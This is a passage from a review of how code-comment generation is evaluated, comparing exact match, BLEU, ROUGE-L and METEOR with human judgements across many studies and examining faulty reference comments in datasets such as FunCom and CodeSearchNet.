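On gaps of more than ten words, T5's rate fell to 13% overall and about 1% for inline comments, while the 5-gram model's rate was 3% overall. The T5 model tested was the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, and a current model would probably score higher.

The study does show that T5 was better than the 5-gram model at reproducing what developers wrote. Of the Javadoc completions that at least one model got exactly right, T5 alone was right on 76% and the 5-gram model alone on 7%. A slight bias in the metric is unlikely to reverse such a large gap.

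The results don't show how many of the failures were acceptable comments, because Mastropaolo and colleagues printed a few examples but didn't sample the failures and judge them, as Ciniselli and colleagues had done for code. T5's success rate on long gaps would rise from 13% to about 14% if 1.5% of the failures were acceptable, as in the code sample, and to 42% if a third were.

At least one of the printed failures is an incorrect comment. The developer's comment ended "add the message to the pending queue", and the next line of code does that, but T5 wrote "add the first one and try again". A small model probably makes many mistakes of this kind, and exact match correctly rejects them. A better model makes fewer, so a larger share of its failures will be good comments that are worded differently, and exact match becomes less informative as models improve.

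Mastropaolo and colleagues also found that T5 was more confident when its completion matched the reference, and they suggested that a tool could hide low-confidence completions. That would avoid many errors, but a model can also have low confidence because a sentence could continue in many good ways. The filter would therefore tend to keep stock phrases and drop comments that the developer could have worded in several ways.

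### Where comments are formulaic

Some parts of a comment leave almost as little choice as code. A Javadoc comment describes each argument after the tag `@param`, followed by the argument's name, and the name has only one correct spelling. Ciurumelea and colleagues measured how much easier such parts are to predict. Their models, from 2023, suggested one word at a time, and these are the shares of first suggestions that matched the developer's next word:

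| Part of the comment | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Longer description | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Parameters | 26.4% | 32.5% |
| Return value | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| Exceptions | 32.3% | 31.7% |

The structured parts were more predictable in both languages, which supports the view that matching suits them better. Even there, the first suggestion missed about two words in three. Some of the advantage may also come from copying, because the parameter entries included the argument's name, which the model could find in the function's code. A correct name doesn't show that the model can explain what the argument does. A benchmark could reasonably use exact match for the tag and the name, and another method for the explanation.

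Ciurumelea and colleagues looked at some of the suggestions that didn't match and called them reasonable. In one, a developer describing when a function raises an error had written that the parameters "are of the wrong" something, and the model suggested "same" instead of "wrong". That is reasonable English but probably incorrect documentation, because it describes the function as failing in a case where it works. Other mismatches may be harmless. Where another developer had written "sequence", the model's first suggestion was "list", and either word might be right, depending on the code.

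Mastropaolo and colleagues found the same pattern on their validation data, where T5 restored all the missing words in 34% of Javadoc comments and 11% of inline comments. They suggest that Javadoc's regular, tagged structure may explain the difference, though T5 was also trained on about five times as many Javadoc examples as inline ones.

Their data preparation also made matching easier. They replaced each link to another part of the program in a Javadoc comment with the same placeholder, so a model could get an exact match without knowing which class or method the developer meant. They also replaced dates and web links with placeholders, and they dropped comments that began with "TODO" or "FIXME" because these are usually specific to one project.

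Repetition within projects may have helped too. Ciurumelea and colleagues kept all the functions of a project on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a model could not learn a project's wording in training and then be tested on it. Mastropaolo and colleagues removed duplicates but assigned methods at random to the two stages of training and took their test data from the second. In one of their successful examples, the comment explains that if normalising a vector fails, the method "catches the exception and return a zero vector of the same" length or type. T5 reproduced twelve words in a row, including the error of "return" for "returns", which the code cannot explain, though it can explain the zero vector. A class for vectors of another size in the same project might well have had the same comment.

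Exact match should work best for licence headers, the legal notices at the top of many source files, because their wording is fixed and a paraphrase would be a defect. Only details such as the year and the copyright holder vary, and the model would need to know them. But none of these studies gives a match rate for licence headers. Collections such as CodeSearchNet consist of functions and their documentation, so they don't normally include notices at the top of a file.

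The nearest evidence is about code rather than licence headers. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) shows the model CodeParrot reproducing a function word for word from a public, Apache-licensed repository. A model that can do that can presumably also reproduce the licence text, which appears in far more files. A perfect score on licence headers would then show that the model remembers a standard text, not that it can describe code.

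## How well do the scores agree with people who read the comments?

Researchers adopted BLEU from translation, where its scores had agreed reasonably well with human judges. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams tested whether it works as well for code comments. They had programmers read model-written comments, then compared the programmers' ratings, or their understanding of the code, with the automatic scores. The agreement ranged from almost none to fairly strong. Much of that variation arose because some teams asked whether a comment resembled the one the developer wrote, while others asked whether it was useful.

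### Why results from translation may not carry over

Gros and colleagues collected no human ratings, but they gave reasons to doubt that the evidence from translation applies to code comments. They compared four comment datasets with WMT19, a standard set of German sentences and their English translations, and found another difference besides the stock phrases in comments. Similar German sentences tend to have similar translations, but similar functions need not have similar comments. For example, replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, and a 0 with a 1, can turn a function that computes a sum into one that computes a factorial, which makes the old comment false even though the code has hardly changed.

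They then tried a method that finds the most similar function in the training data and returns its comment unchanged. Its BLEU scores matched or beat those previously reported for neural models. This shows that a model could reach the usual scores without understanding the function it is describing. It doesn't show that the neural models' comments were bad, because programmers copy a lot of code and a borrowed comment can be correct.

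Shi and colleagues measured how much duplicated code can raise a score. TL-CodeSum, a widely used dataset of Java methods and their comments, had some of the same code in its training and test data. When the team removed 2,265 duplicated methods from the 8,714 in the test set, the corpus-level BLEU of one model, Astattgru, fell from 27.1 to 7.5, and the scores of the other four models also fell sharply.

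### Do high-scoring comments help people understand code?

Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization*, tested directly whether comments help people understand code. Their 45 participants were students and developers with less than five years' experience, including 35 undergraduates. Each participant saw ten Java methods from a set of 50, some with the developer's summary and some with a neural model's. They answered three open questions about each method, such as when the program would call it or what a particular change would do. Four raters graded the answers from 1 to 5, and 1,100 answers were usable.

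Participants scored 3.52 on average with the developers' summaries and 3.40 with the model's, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). For the 564 answers participants gave with a model's summary, the team calculated Spearman's correlation between the summary's automatic score and the answer's grade. Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1 like Pearson's r, but compares rank orders instead of the numbers themselves. It was 0.14 for BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE, so the scores barely predicted who would understand the code.

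The evidence for even a weak link is thinner than the p-values for these two correlations, 0.0008 and 0.0004, make it look. Those values are consistent with a calculation that treats all 564 answers as independent, but the answers concerned only 50 methods, each with one machine-written summary.

The test may also not have been sensitive enough to judge BLEU by. The participants could read the code as well as the summary, and replacing the model's summary with the developer's raised the average grade by only 0.12. They also rated each summary from 1 to 5, and their ratings had no correlation with their grades (−0.02). Stapleton and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which summaries help them, but the summaries may instead have had too little effect on the answers for any measure of their quality to predict the grades.

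A coding task in the same study suggests how much a few words can matter. Participants had to write a missing method for a graph, a structure of linked points. The program stored the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table showing which points are connected. The machine-written summaries didn't mention the matrix, and only 20% of the participants who received them used it in their solution, compared with 75% of those who received the developers' summaries. The team reports this as an observation, not a statistical result. An overlap metric would have counted "adjacency matrix" as two missing words, no more important than any other two.

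### Readers who judge resemblance and readers who judge quality

Correlations are much higher when readers, like the metric, judge how similar two summaries are. Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, hired 30 professional programmers with an average of 9.3 years' Java experience. Each went through 210 methods from FunCom, which took about three and a half hours. For each method, they first saw one summary, either the developer's or a neural model's, and rated its accuracy, completeness and conciseness. They then saw the other summary and rated, on a four-point scale, how far they agreed that the two were similar.

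BLEU's Spearman correlation with these similarity ratings was 0.72. Most of the other scores did better, including most overlap metrics, and the best embedding metric reached 0.82. When two raters judged the same pair of comments, they gave the same rating 46% of the time and were one step apart another 42% of the time.

BLEU's figure of 0.72 measures how well it agrees with human raters about how similar the model's comment is to the developer's. If a model correctly describes something about the function that the developer left out, a rater judging similarity will say that the comments are not similar, and BLEU will give a low score. The rater and BLEU agree, but neither has measured whether the model's comment was plausible.

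Shi and colleagues got almost the same answer to almost the same question. Five people with more than two years of development experience rated 300 generated summaries, 100 from each of three datasets, for similarity to the reference on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings agreed very closely. On individual summaries, the best of the six BLEU variants had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the average rating.

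Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality*, recruited 24 people to judge comments against the code. Fifteen were professional developers and the rest were graduate students. For each of 200 Java methods, they saw four comments without knowing that one was written by the developer and the other three by different models. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 on six questions, two each about its language, content and usefulness. Six people rated each comment. The team did the same for 200 commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to code changes.

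METEOR came closest to the ratings, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.7, not far below the correlation of about 0.8 between one reader and another. Hu and colleagues still conclude that the metrics can't replace people. They left out cases in which readers gave the reference, the developer's own comment, a low rating. That helps the metrics, because a model gets a high score for copying a bad reference. In the comment task, though, only two references had low ratings, so the exclusion can't have changed much there.

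The scores for individual comments could differ greatly from readers' judgments. One generated comment scored 66% on ROUGE-L because it shared the phrase "attempts to transition the entry from" with the developer's own comment. All six developers who read the generated comment found it of minimal use.

The averages for the three comment models, with the overlap scores as percentages, were:

| Source of the comments | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | SPICE | Readers: covers the content | Readers: useful |
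|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re2Com | 21.06 | 16.04 | 36.20 | 21.75 | 3.21 | 2.80 |
| Hybrid-DeepCom | 21.01 | 15.87 | 33.10 | 21.41 | 2.57 | 2.26 |
| Code2Seq | 15.56 | 14.43 | 30.77 | 22.13 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Developers | – | – | – | – | 4.45 | 4.28 |

Re2Com and Hybrid-DeepCom are tied on BLEU, but readers put Re2Com more than half a point ahead on both questions. SPICE, a metric from image captioning that compares the objects and relations mentioned in two texts, ranks Code2Seq first, although readers rated that model the worst by a wide margin. METEOR, which agreed best with readers on single comments, ranks the models in the same order as readers did but separates the top two by only 0.17 points.

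A model called NNGen scored highest on every automatic metric for commit messages. Readers rated another model, PtrGNCMsg, slightly higher for content and usefulness, although its language was clumsier and its BLEU score was the lowest of the three models, four points below NNGen's.

### How big a gap between models counts?

Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, studied these scores as researchers use them, to call one model better than another. They collected judgements from 226 people. The ratings included an overall quality score from 0 to 100, according to *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023), which reused the data to test a new metric called SIDE.

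When two models differed by less than two points on a metric, people did not reliably prefer the one with the higher score. For gaps of two to five points, METEOR and chrF (which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words) became highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU was still unreliable. Roy and colleagues point out that researchers often use marginal improvements in these scores to choose between competing models.

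By this standard, the METEOR differences in the table are too small to rely on, since the best and worst models are only 1.6 points apart. The BLEU gap between Code2Seq and the other models is more than five points, and readers' judgments matched it.

The threshold probably depends on the data. *Out of the BLEU* describes a similar test for generated code. On a set of one-line Python programs, no metric could identify the better model with more than 95% certainty if the models' scores were less than five points apart. On a set of classes that all had similar structures, a two-point difference was enough.

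It also depends on what a point is. Shi and colleagues scored the same outputs of five models with six variants of BLEU. These are the results for three of the variants on TL-CodeSum, after the team had removed the duplicates:

| Model | Corpus-level, unsmoothed | Averaged over comments, unsmoothed | Averaged over comments, smoothed by adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rencos | 22.98 | 21.39 | 29.81 |
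| NCS | 18.37 | 18.94 | 27.99 |
| CodeNN | 8.90 | 7.24 | 15.64 |
| Astattgru | 7.50 | 5.53 | 13.35 |
| Deepcom | 4.03 | 3.51 | 11.26 |

The gap between the top two models, Rencos and NCS, is 4.6 points by the first method, 2.5 by the second and 1.8 by the third. A researcher who requires a two-point gap would call Rencos better under the first two methods but decline to choose under the third. CodeNN scores higher than Deepcom under every method, but Deepcom's score under the third is higher than CodeNN's under the first.

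Software errors made this worse. Many researchers calculated BLEU with NLTK, a Python toolkit. Shi and colleagues found that one of its smoothing methods gave the same set of summaries a score of 36.5, 42.4 or 28.4, depending on the NLTK version. In one version, the precision for very short texts could exceed 700%. They reported the fault and supplied a fix. They also found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers that had used different BLEU variants.

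### Single comments and whole test sets

"Corpus-level" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to the pooled formula for BLEU, or to a kind of agreement in which a metric's average score for a whole test set rises and falls with the average human rating. A metric can do badly on single comments and still show this kind of agreement, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

Take the three candidate comments on the function that counts active users, with their METEOR scores. Suppose three models each comment on ten functions, and every comment is of one of these kinds:

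| Model | True, near copy (1.00) | True, reworded (0.33) | False, near copy (0.81) | Correct comments | Average METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 0.77 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.46 |

METEOR ranks X and Y correctly if the test compares only those two models. But every false comment from either model scores more than twice as high as every reworded true one. This flaw doesn't show in the averages because X and Y reword equally often, so rewording lowers both averages by the same amount.

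Model Z makes no mistakes but has the lowest average score. The penalty for rewording doesn't average out, because Z rewords much more often than the other models. A larger test set with the same proportions would produce the same averages. A model that wrote ten comments of the false kind would score 0.81, higher than both Y and Z.

Shi and colleagues tested agreement for single summaries and for sets of summaries. From their 300 summaries, they drew 5,000 random sets of each size, ranging from 20 to 100, and compared each set's BLEU score with its average human rating. Their main statistic was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best BLEU variant averages scores over comments, with smoothing that depends on comment length. Its tau was 0.54 for single summaries and about 0.65 for sets of every size tested.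 Corpus-level BLEU had a tau of only 0.37 for sets of 100. This may be partly because its formula gives long comments more weight, while the human average counts every comment equally.

It may seem odd that sets of 100 agreed no better than sets of 20. But for random sets, the arithmetic of Pearson's correlation leads one to expect this. Averaging n comments divides the variance of the scores by n, the variance of the ratings by n, and the covariance between them by n as well. The three changes cancel:

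```
correlation of averages = (cov / n) / √((var_score / n) × (var_rating / n))
                        = correlation of single comments
```

The early rise from 0.54 to 0.65 probably comes instead from averaging, which evens out the many tied or extreme scores that single short comments produce.

Average scores agree with readers better than single scores do when the sets come from models of different quality, because random errors shrink as the set grows but the difference between the models doesn't. Shi and colleagues mixed all their summaries together before drawing the sets, so their correlations show which formula agrees most closely with readers, but not how often it would pick the better of two models, which Roy and colleagues' study does show.

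### What a correlation of 0.7 is worth

Leaving ties aside, the probability that a score and human readers agree on which of two randomly chosen comments is better is (1 + tau) / 2, where tau is Kendall's tau. METEOR had a tau of about 0.5 in Hu and colleagues' study, so it would agree with readers about 75% of the time. Two human readers, with a tau of about 0.7, would agree with each other about 85% of the time. Unsmoothed BLEU had a tau of 0.32 for single summaries in Shi and colleagues' study, so it would agree with readers 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

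These are averages over easy and hard pairs. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.72, the figure for BLEU in Haque and colleagues' study, then when readers' ratings of two comments differ by two standard deviations, the better comment gets the higher score about 93% of the time. This falls to 77% when the ratings differ by one standard deviation and 57% when they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is typical of pairs of comments from good models.

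Averaging over a whole test set removes most of this random error. If the scores of single comments had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance would move a model's average on CodeSearchNet's 26,897 Java test methods by only about 0.15 points, so a two-point difference between two models would be far too large to be luck. Yet Roy and colleagues found differences of under two points unreliable. Their human ratings presumably covered far fewer comments than a full test set, which would explain some of the disagreement. The rest may come from errors like the one that puts Z last, which depend on a model's writing style and don't shrink with more data.

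For someone choosing between two models, the correlation between scores and human ratings of single comments matters less than whether the models phrase things alike, as two versions of one model probably do. If the models phrase things differently, a correlation of 0.7 gives little assurance that the higher-scoring one is better.

### The case for keeping corpus-level BLEU

There are good practical reasons to keep using BLEU, which Haque and colleagues list even as they criticize the metric. It is easy to understand, takes very little computation, and lets other researchers repeat an evaluation on tens of thousands of comments. At the 60 dollars an hour that Haque and colleagues paid, their study of 210 methods and one model cost about 6,300 dollars in wages. The FunCom test set has more than 90,000 methods. At a minute each, one programmer would need 1,500 hours to read a single model's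 comments on them, which would cost 90,000 dollars for each model evaluated.

They also cite Reiter's review of papers that had used both BLEU and human evaluation. It found that BLEU agreed with the human results only for whole test sets. On this view, the low correlations for single comments are irrelevant, and dropping BLEU would prevent researchers from comparing new work with years of published results.

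Large score differences are a fairly reliable sign that one model is better than another. In Shi and colleagues' results without duplicates, all six BLEU variants ranked the five models in the same order. With duplicates included, the variants disagreed only about Astattgru and CodeNN. Corpus-level BLEU put Astattgru about one point ahead, and the other five put CodeNN ahead. Readers in Hu and colleagues' study agreed with BLEU that Code2Seq was much worse than the other two comment models. A ten-point gap between models trained on the same data is unlikely to result from chance differences in wording.

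Comparability with earlier papers is a limited reason to report corpus-level BLEU, because scores are comparable only if the variant, software version and test data were all the same. Shi and colleagues show that they often weren't, and that some papers didn't describe their variant correctly. Researchers can avoid the problem by rerunning the older models and scoring everything with one program, as that team did. They can then also calculate METEOR or chrF with no extra effort, and Roy and colleagues found both more reliable for moderate gaps between models. Corpus-level BLEU is then useful mainly as a secondary metric.

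### Longer comments from better models

In these studies, people rated comments written by small neural networks trained on comment datasets. Haque and colleagues already called their networks outdated in 2022. The studies can't show whether the scores agree less with human ratings of comments by current language models, but there are reasons to expect they do.

Better grammar is unlikely to be the cause, because the three comment models in Hu and colleagues' study already wrote fluently. Readers rated their comments between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.7 for the developers' comments. The models' comments lacked content, and that is where current models have the most room to improve.

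If the comments were more consistently good, metric scores would correlate less with human ratings, even if the metrics stayed just as accurate. A correlation depends on how much the comments differ in quality, because it is easier to tell a good comment from a hopeless one than from another good one. If the spread in quality were half as wide and the metric's errors were the same size, a correlation of 0.7 would drop to about 0.44. The human readers in Hu and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. Their ratings of how well a comment covered the content, which varied widely, had a correlation of 0.81 with one another. Their ratings of naturalness, where nearly every comment did well, had a correlation of only 0.51.

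Length is the second reason. The developers' comments in that study averaged under 12 words. Suppose a current model writes 40 words, of which the first 12 repeat the developer's comment exactly and the other 28 correctly explain the arguments and a special case. The comment would score only 0.46 on ROUGE-L and 0.27 on BLEU-4, because both penalize the extra words, but 0.81 on METEOR, which gives more weight to recall. Readers might mark it down for wordiness, but they would hardly call it less than half as good as the 12-word version. The choice of overlap metric could therefore matter even more for long comments than it did in 2021.

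The third reason is style. The networks in the older studies learned from the same kind of comments that later served as references, so they shared the developers' habits of phrasing. A general-purpose language model that is only given a function and asked to document it has its own habits, as model Z does. To measure the effect, researchers would need people to rate comments by several such models against the code, as Hu and colleagues' readers did, and then compare the ratings with the scores both within each model and between models. Katzy and colleagues' human labels for comments by large language models could be a starting point.

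## What if the reference is the worse comment?

Every string-matching metric gives its highest score to a copy of the reference. If the developer's comment is outdated, vague or garbled, a model that copies it scores higher than one that writes a better comment. In several recent studies, readers who rated the developers' comments alongside generated ones preferred the generated ones. The result depends a good deal on who wrote the developers' comments and which questions the readers answered.

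### What the collected comments look like

Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, examined four collections that researchers use to train and test code summarisation models. (This is a different Shi from the one whose team compared BLEU variants.) Nine people sorted 1,600 pairs of code and comments and identified twelve kinds of fault, seven in the comments and five in the code. The team then wrote a program that finds these faults with fixed rules, and ran it on all four collections. These are the shares of comments with each fault:

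| Fault in the comment | FunCom (Java) | TL-CodeSum (Java) | CodeSearchNet (Java part) | PCSD (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence cut short | 17.1% | 0% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| Sentence runs on into other text | 0% | 22.8% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Stray HTML tags or links | 9.7% | 3.2% | 24.4% | 0.5% |
| Variable names split into words | 24.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remnants of text in other languages | 0.5% | 0% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
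| Questions | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Placeholders and notes on unfinished work | 3.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Any of these | 40.9% | 25.4% | 36.1% | 26.5% |

Most of these faults come from the researchers' processing. One developer wrote that a method returns the high value "for an item within a series", but FunCom kept only the text before the line break, "returns the high value". In CodeSearchNet, HTML paragraph tags left a stray "p" at each end of "p builds the jaspic application context p". A model that has learned to add these letters gets a BLEU-4 score of 1, while a model that writes the sentence without them gets 0.67 because its comment is two words shorter than the reference.

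Models pick up such habits. Shi, Mu and colleagues trained three models on the original data, and for one method all three wrote "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". The word "code" comes from a formatting tag, and the sentence should have ended before "and". After training on the cleaned data, all three described the method correctly.

Faults that the developers introduced, such as the comment "description of the method" above a method that opens a file, were rarer. But rules that look for tags and punctuation can't find a fluent sentence that is trivial or false. Shi, Mu and colleagues cite an analysis of five open-source projects in which nearly a third of the comments did not help anyone understand the system. In *An Empirical Study on Distilling ChatGPT for Advancing Code Intelligence Tasks*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023) cite a finding that more than a third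 of CodeSearchNet's Java comments don't describe what the code mainly does. They also say that 22.8% of TL-CodeSum's comments don't match their code, but that figure is the share of run-on sentences in the table.

False comments are harder to count. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports that many reference summaries in the CodeXGLUE benchmark are incorrect. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), a trained classifier flagged 15% of human references as inconsistent with their code, and at most 4% of the comments from each of six language models.

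*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to update comments when the code changes. The paper gives an example from JetBrains's Android tools. A method loaded a list of IDs from a file and returned their names, and its comment described this. A developer changed the method to return true or false and shortened the comment to "Loads resource IDs from R.txt file", which is correct but doesn't mention the return value. LLMCup wrote the same sentence but added "and returns true if successful" at the end.

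The tool's comment is more complete than the developer's, but it scores only 0.71 on ROUGE-L and 0.46 on BLEU-4. If the developer had forgotten to update the comment, the old, false sentence would have been the reference. A model that copied it would have scored 1, while the tool's correct comment would have scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L.

### Readers who rated both comments

*Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a comparison in which readers did not know who had written what. Fifteen volunteers with more than three years' development experience, nine of them undergraduates, rated five summaries for each of 150 functions in Java, Python and C. One summary was the developer's and the others came from four language models. The developers' summaries averaged between 3.05 and 3.56 out of 5, depending on the programming language, and GPT-4's between 4.06 and 4.25.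 The study (2024) also gives overlap scores, shown here for Java as percentages:

| Source of the summary | Readers (1 to 5) | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.17 | 9.46 | 28.36 | 17.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 12.49 | 31.87 | 16.74 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 3.93 | 13.00 | 32.21 | 17.90 |
| StarChat-β | 3.18 | 18.95 | 38.43 | 18.19 |
| Developers | 3.19 | – | – | – |

BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the four models in exactly the reverse of the readers' order. StarChat-β's comments were closest to the developers' wording, and readers rated them almost the same as the developers' comments, which is about what a good imitation of the references should get. In Python and C, too, StarChat-β had the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest reader rating of the four models.

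The developers' comments seem to lose mainly because they leave things out. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had nine people with master's degrees in computing rate 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three people rating each summary. For Java, the developers' summaries were as concise as GPT-4's (4.80 and 4.81 out of 5), but they averaged 2.97 for content coverage, while GPT-4's averaged 4.68. The raters agreed closely on coverage, so the difference was more than a matter of taste. However, the team had chosen the longest functions in its benchmark, where a short comment has the most to leave out.

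In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a generated comment could replace the original. They took 142 classes and 273 methods from three widely used Java projects, all from files newer than the models' training data, and replaced the 6% of original comments that they considered inaccurate. Two of the researchers then graded GPT-3.5's comments against the originals and settled their differences by discussion. They judged 58.8% of the generated comments at least equivalent to the original, including the 27.7% they called superior for adding useful information.

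| Grade | Share of comments | Median BLEU | Median ROUGE-L | Median METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior to the original | 27.7% | 18.9 | 58.1 | 47.1 |
| Equivalent | 31.1% | 34.2 | 55.1 | 50.0 |
| Needs minor changes | 21.4% | 29.1 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| Needs major changes | 17.1% | 33.1 | 31.6 | 31.0 |
| Entirely incorrect | 2.7% | 25.9 | 33.3 | 30.6 |

The superior comments had the lowest median BLEU of any grade, and BLEU correlated negatively with the grades (Spearman −0.28). BLEU was also much lower for classes than for methods (a median of 19.9 against 35.0), although the graders found a larger share of the class comments at least equivalent to the original (71.8% against 52.0%). ROUGE-L and METEOR did better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.30. None of the three metrics showed a statistically significant difference between incorrect comments and those that needed only minor changes,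 but only about eleven comments were entirely incorrect, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

The group had reported similar results two years earlier in *Using Large Language Models to Document Code* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2024). They used the same projects, model and scale, and rated 22.4% of 709 comments superior. Four of the five examples that illustrate the grades appear in both papers, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

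Ge and colleagues compared developers with a model on updating comments after a code change. Their tool, running on GPT-4o, reproduced the developer's new comment in 38.3% of 8,125 test cases, ignoring capitals and formatting. Exact match counts the rest as failures. From the cases where the two comments differed, the team drew 100 at random and showed both versions to seven graduate students, without saying which was which. The students' average ratings out of 5 were:

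| Question | Tool's comment | Developer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with the new code? | 4.14 | 3.81 |
| Is the language clear and natural? | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Does it help in understanding the method? | 4.42 | 4.37 |

So the comments that failed exact match were, on average, at least as good as the references. The difference in helpfulness is too small to mean much with seven raters. The sample also leaves out comments identical to their references, which would have received the same ratings, so the tool's lead on consistency would shrink from 0.33 to about 0.20 over the whole test set.

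### The cost of saying more

BLEU and ROUGE-L both penalize extra words, even when they are true. On ROUGE-L, a comment that repeats the whole reference but is twice as long scores 0.67, the same as a comment that repeats only the first half of the reference.

In one example from the 2024 preprint, the original comment described a Java class as a simple `PropertyDescriptor`, which is hardly more than the class's name. GPT-3.5's superior comment listed what the class stores and what its methods do, but its BLEU score was 7.2%. Another comment scored 26.8%, even though it needed major changes because it left out most of what the original explained.

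The penalty for extra words comes from precision, but Guelman and colleagues describe ROUGE-L as a recall-oriented metric. If their software calculated recall alone, extra words would not lower the score, which would explain why the superior comments had the highest median ROUGE-L in their table.

Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, also blame length for the low BLEU and ROUGE scores of comments that five language models wrote for C and C++ code. They tested the comments' usefulness by timing 22 computer science students as they fixed bugs. When the models had only the code, GPT-4o's comments had the highest BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores. But students took 27.3 minutes on average with these comments, longer than with any other model's. They took 19.8 minutes with comments from OpenAI's o3, 26.4 with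 the original comments and 34.4 with none.

The overlap scores were more useful for comparing two versions of the same model. When o3 also received the project's design documents, its BLEU-4 score rose from 0.14 to 0.22 and the average time fell to 17.1 minutes. The experiment may exaggerate the value of detail. The team inserted the bugs after the models had written their comments, so a precise description of the original behaviour could lead a student straight to the bug.

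Length doesn't explain all of the mismatch between scores and readers' judgments. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5's comments on methods were typically only 30 characters longer than the originals, and its comments on classes were slightly shorter. The Java results above came from an instruction to write a short comment in one sentence, and BLEU still reversed the readers' ranking.

### The case for the developer's comment

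More detail doesn't always improve a comment. Guelman and colleagues' example of a superior comment describes a class in Guava, Google's Java library, that keeps track of objects to be closed later. The original is one sentence. GPT-3.5 added which types of object the class accepts in two editions of the library, a warning about older software versions, and a statement that "the method" is compatible with both editions, although the comment describes a class. The graders counted these additions in the model's favour. The model probably copied them from a comment on a method inside the class, since they would be hard to infer from code, so someone now has to keep the same information up to date in two places.

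Readers from outside a project may also undervalue comments written for people who work on it. In Crupi and colleagues' study, a summary got the top mark for fluency and understandability only if it required no specialist knowledge. The developers' summaries averaged 3.71 and GPT-4's 4.82, but a colleague who already knows the project might not need the extra explanation. Fluent text may also seem more accurate than it is, because judging style is much quicker than checking claims against unfamiliar code. For instance, participants' ratings in Stapleton and colleagues' study did not predict how well they understood the code.

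Developers also know things that the code doesn't show. In *A Topic Guided Pointer-Generator Model for Generating Natural Language Code Summaries* (2021), human summaries tended to give the reasons for the code, while generated ones described its internal workings. Haque and colleagues found a similar difference, and their readers rated the developers' summaries less accurate but more complete. The models in both studies are old, but the limitation remains when a model receives only the function. One method in Guelman and colleagues' sample only stores a true-or-false setting called `fixedInput`. The developer explains in the comment that turning it on makes the resulting code faster but leaves the result undefined for unknown keys. GPT-3.5 wrote only that the method sets whether the input is fixed, which a reader could guess from the name.

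A model may also not know a project's conventions. Guava's comment on a method that reverses an array gives an equivalent call, notes that the method is probably faster, and records the version that introduced it. GPT-3.5 left out those three details and added a separate entry for the array, which Guava's comment doesn't have, describing it as "the array to be reversed". The graders asked for only minor changes, but a maintainer who follows the project's style might have rewritten the whole comment.

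The models' advantage disappeared when the references came from people paid to write them well. For *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), researchers hired programmers to read entire projects and explain why each of 40 Java methods exists. Ten readers compared these summaries with those of Google's Gemini and preferred the programmers' overall by a modest margin. A smaller model trained on other summaries from the same set did about as well as the programmers. Its summaries and theirs both averaged 2.685 out of 4 for helping readers understand why the method exists. Readers preferred the model's summary in about 215 of 400 direct comparisons, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

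Most developers' comments are not false, either. *ReFEree* (2026) tested a method for finding factual errors on 183 human-written docstrings, which contained few. The 6% that Guelman and colleagues rejected is also fairly low, though their three projects are unusually well maintained. A typical reference is more likely to be thin than wrong, and automatically collected ones may also be garbled.

### What a low score can mean

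When a model is weak, a low score usually means a bad comment. Guelman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what a low score means for a stronger model. They judged about 115 of the 415 comments superior to the originals, and about 57 of those had a BLEU score of 18.9 or less. About 82 comments were incorrect or needed major changes. The median score for each of those two groups was well above 18.9, so at most 40 of the 82 can have scored below it. In that sample, a comment with a BLEU score this low was more likely to be better than the original than to be incorrect or need major changes.

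How often the reference is the worse comment would differ with stricter graders, another model or less carefully maintained projects, and researchers can't tell from the scores alone. They can take a sample of low-scoring comments and have people rate each one and its reference against the code, without knowing which the developer wrote.

The remedy depends on the cause the researchers find. If the references are garbled, they need to clean the data. If the generated comments lack facts that only the developers knew, the model needs more information about the project, such as the design documents that Mitra and colleagues supplied. If readers prefer the generated comments, the model doesn't need to change, and training it to score higher could make its comments worse.

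## Is the fault peculiar to code, or common to all generated text?

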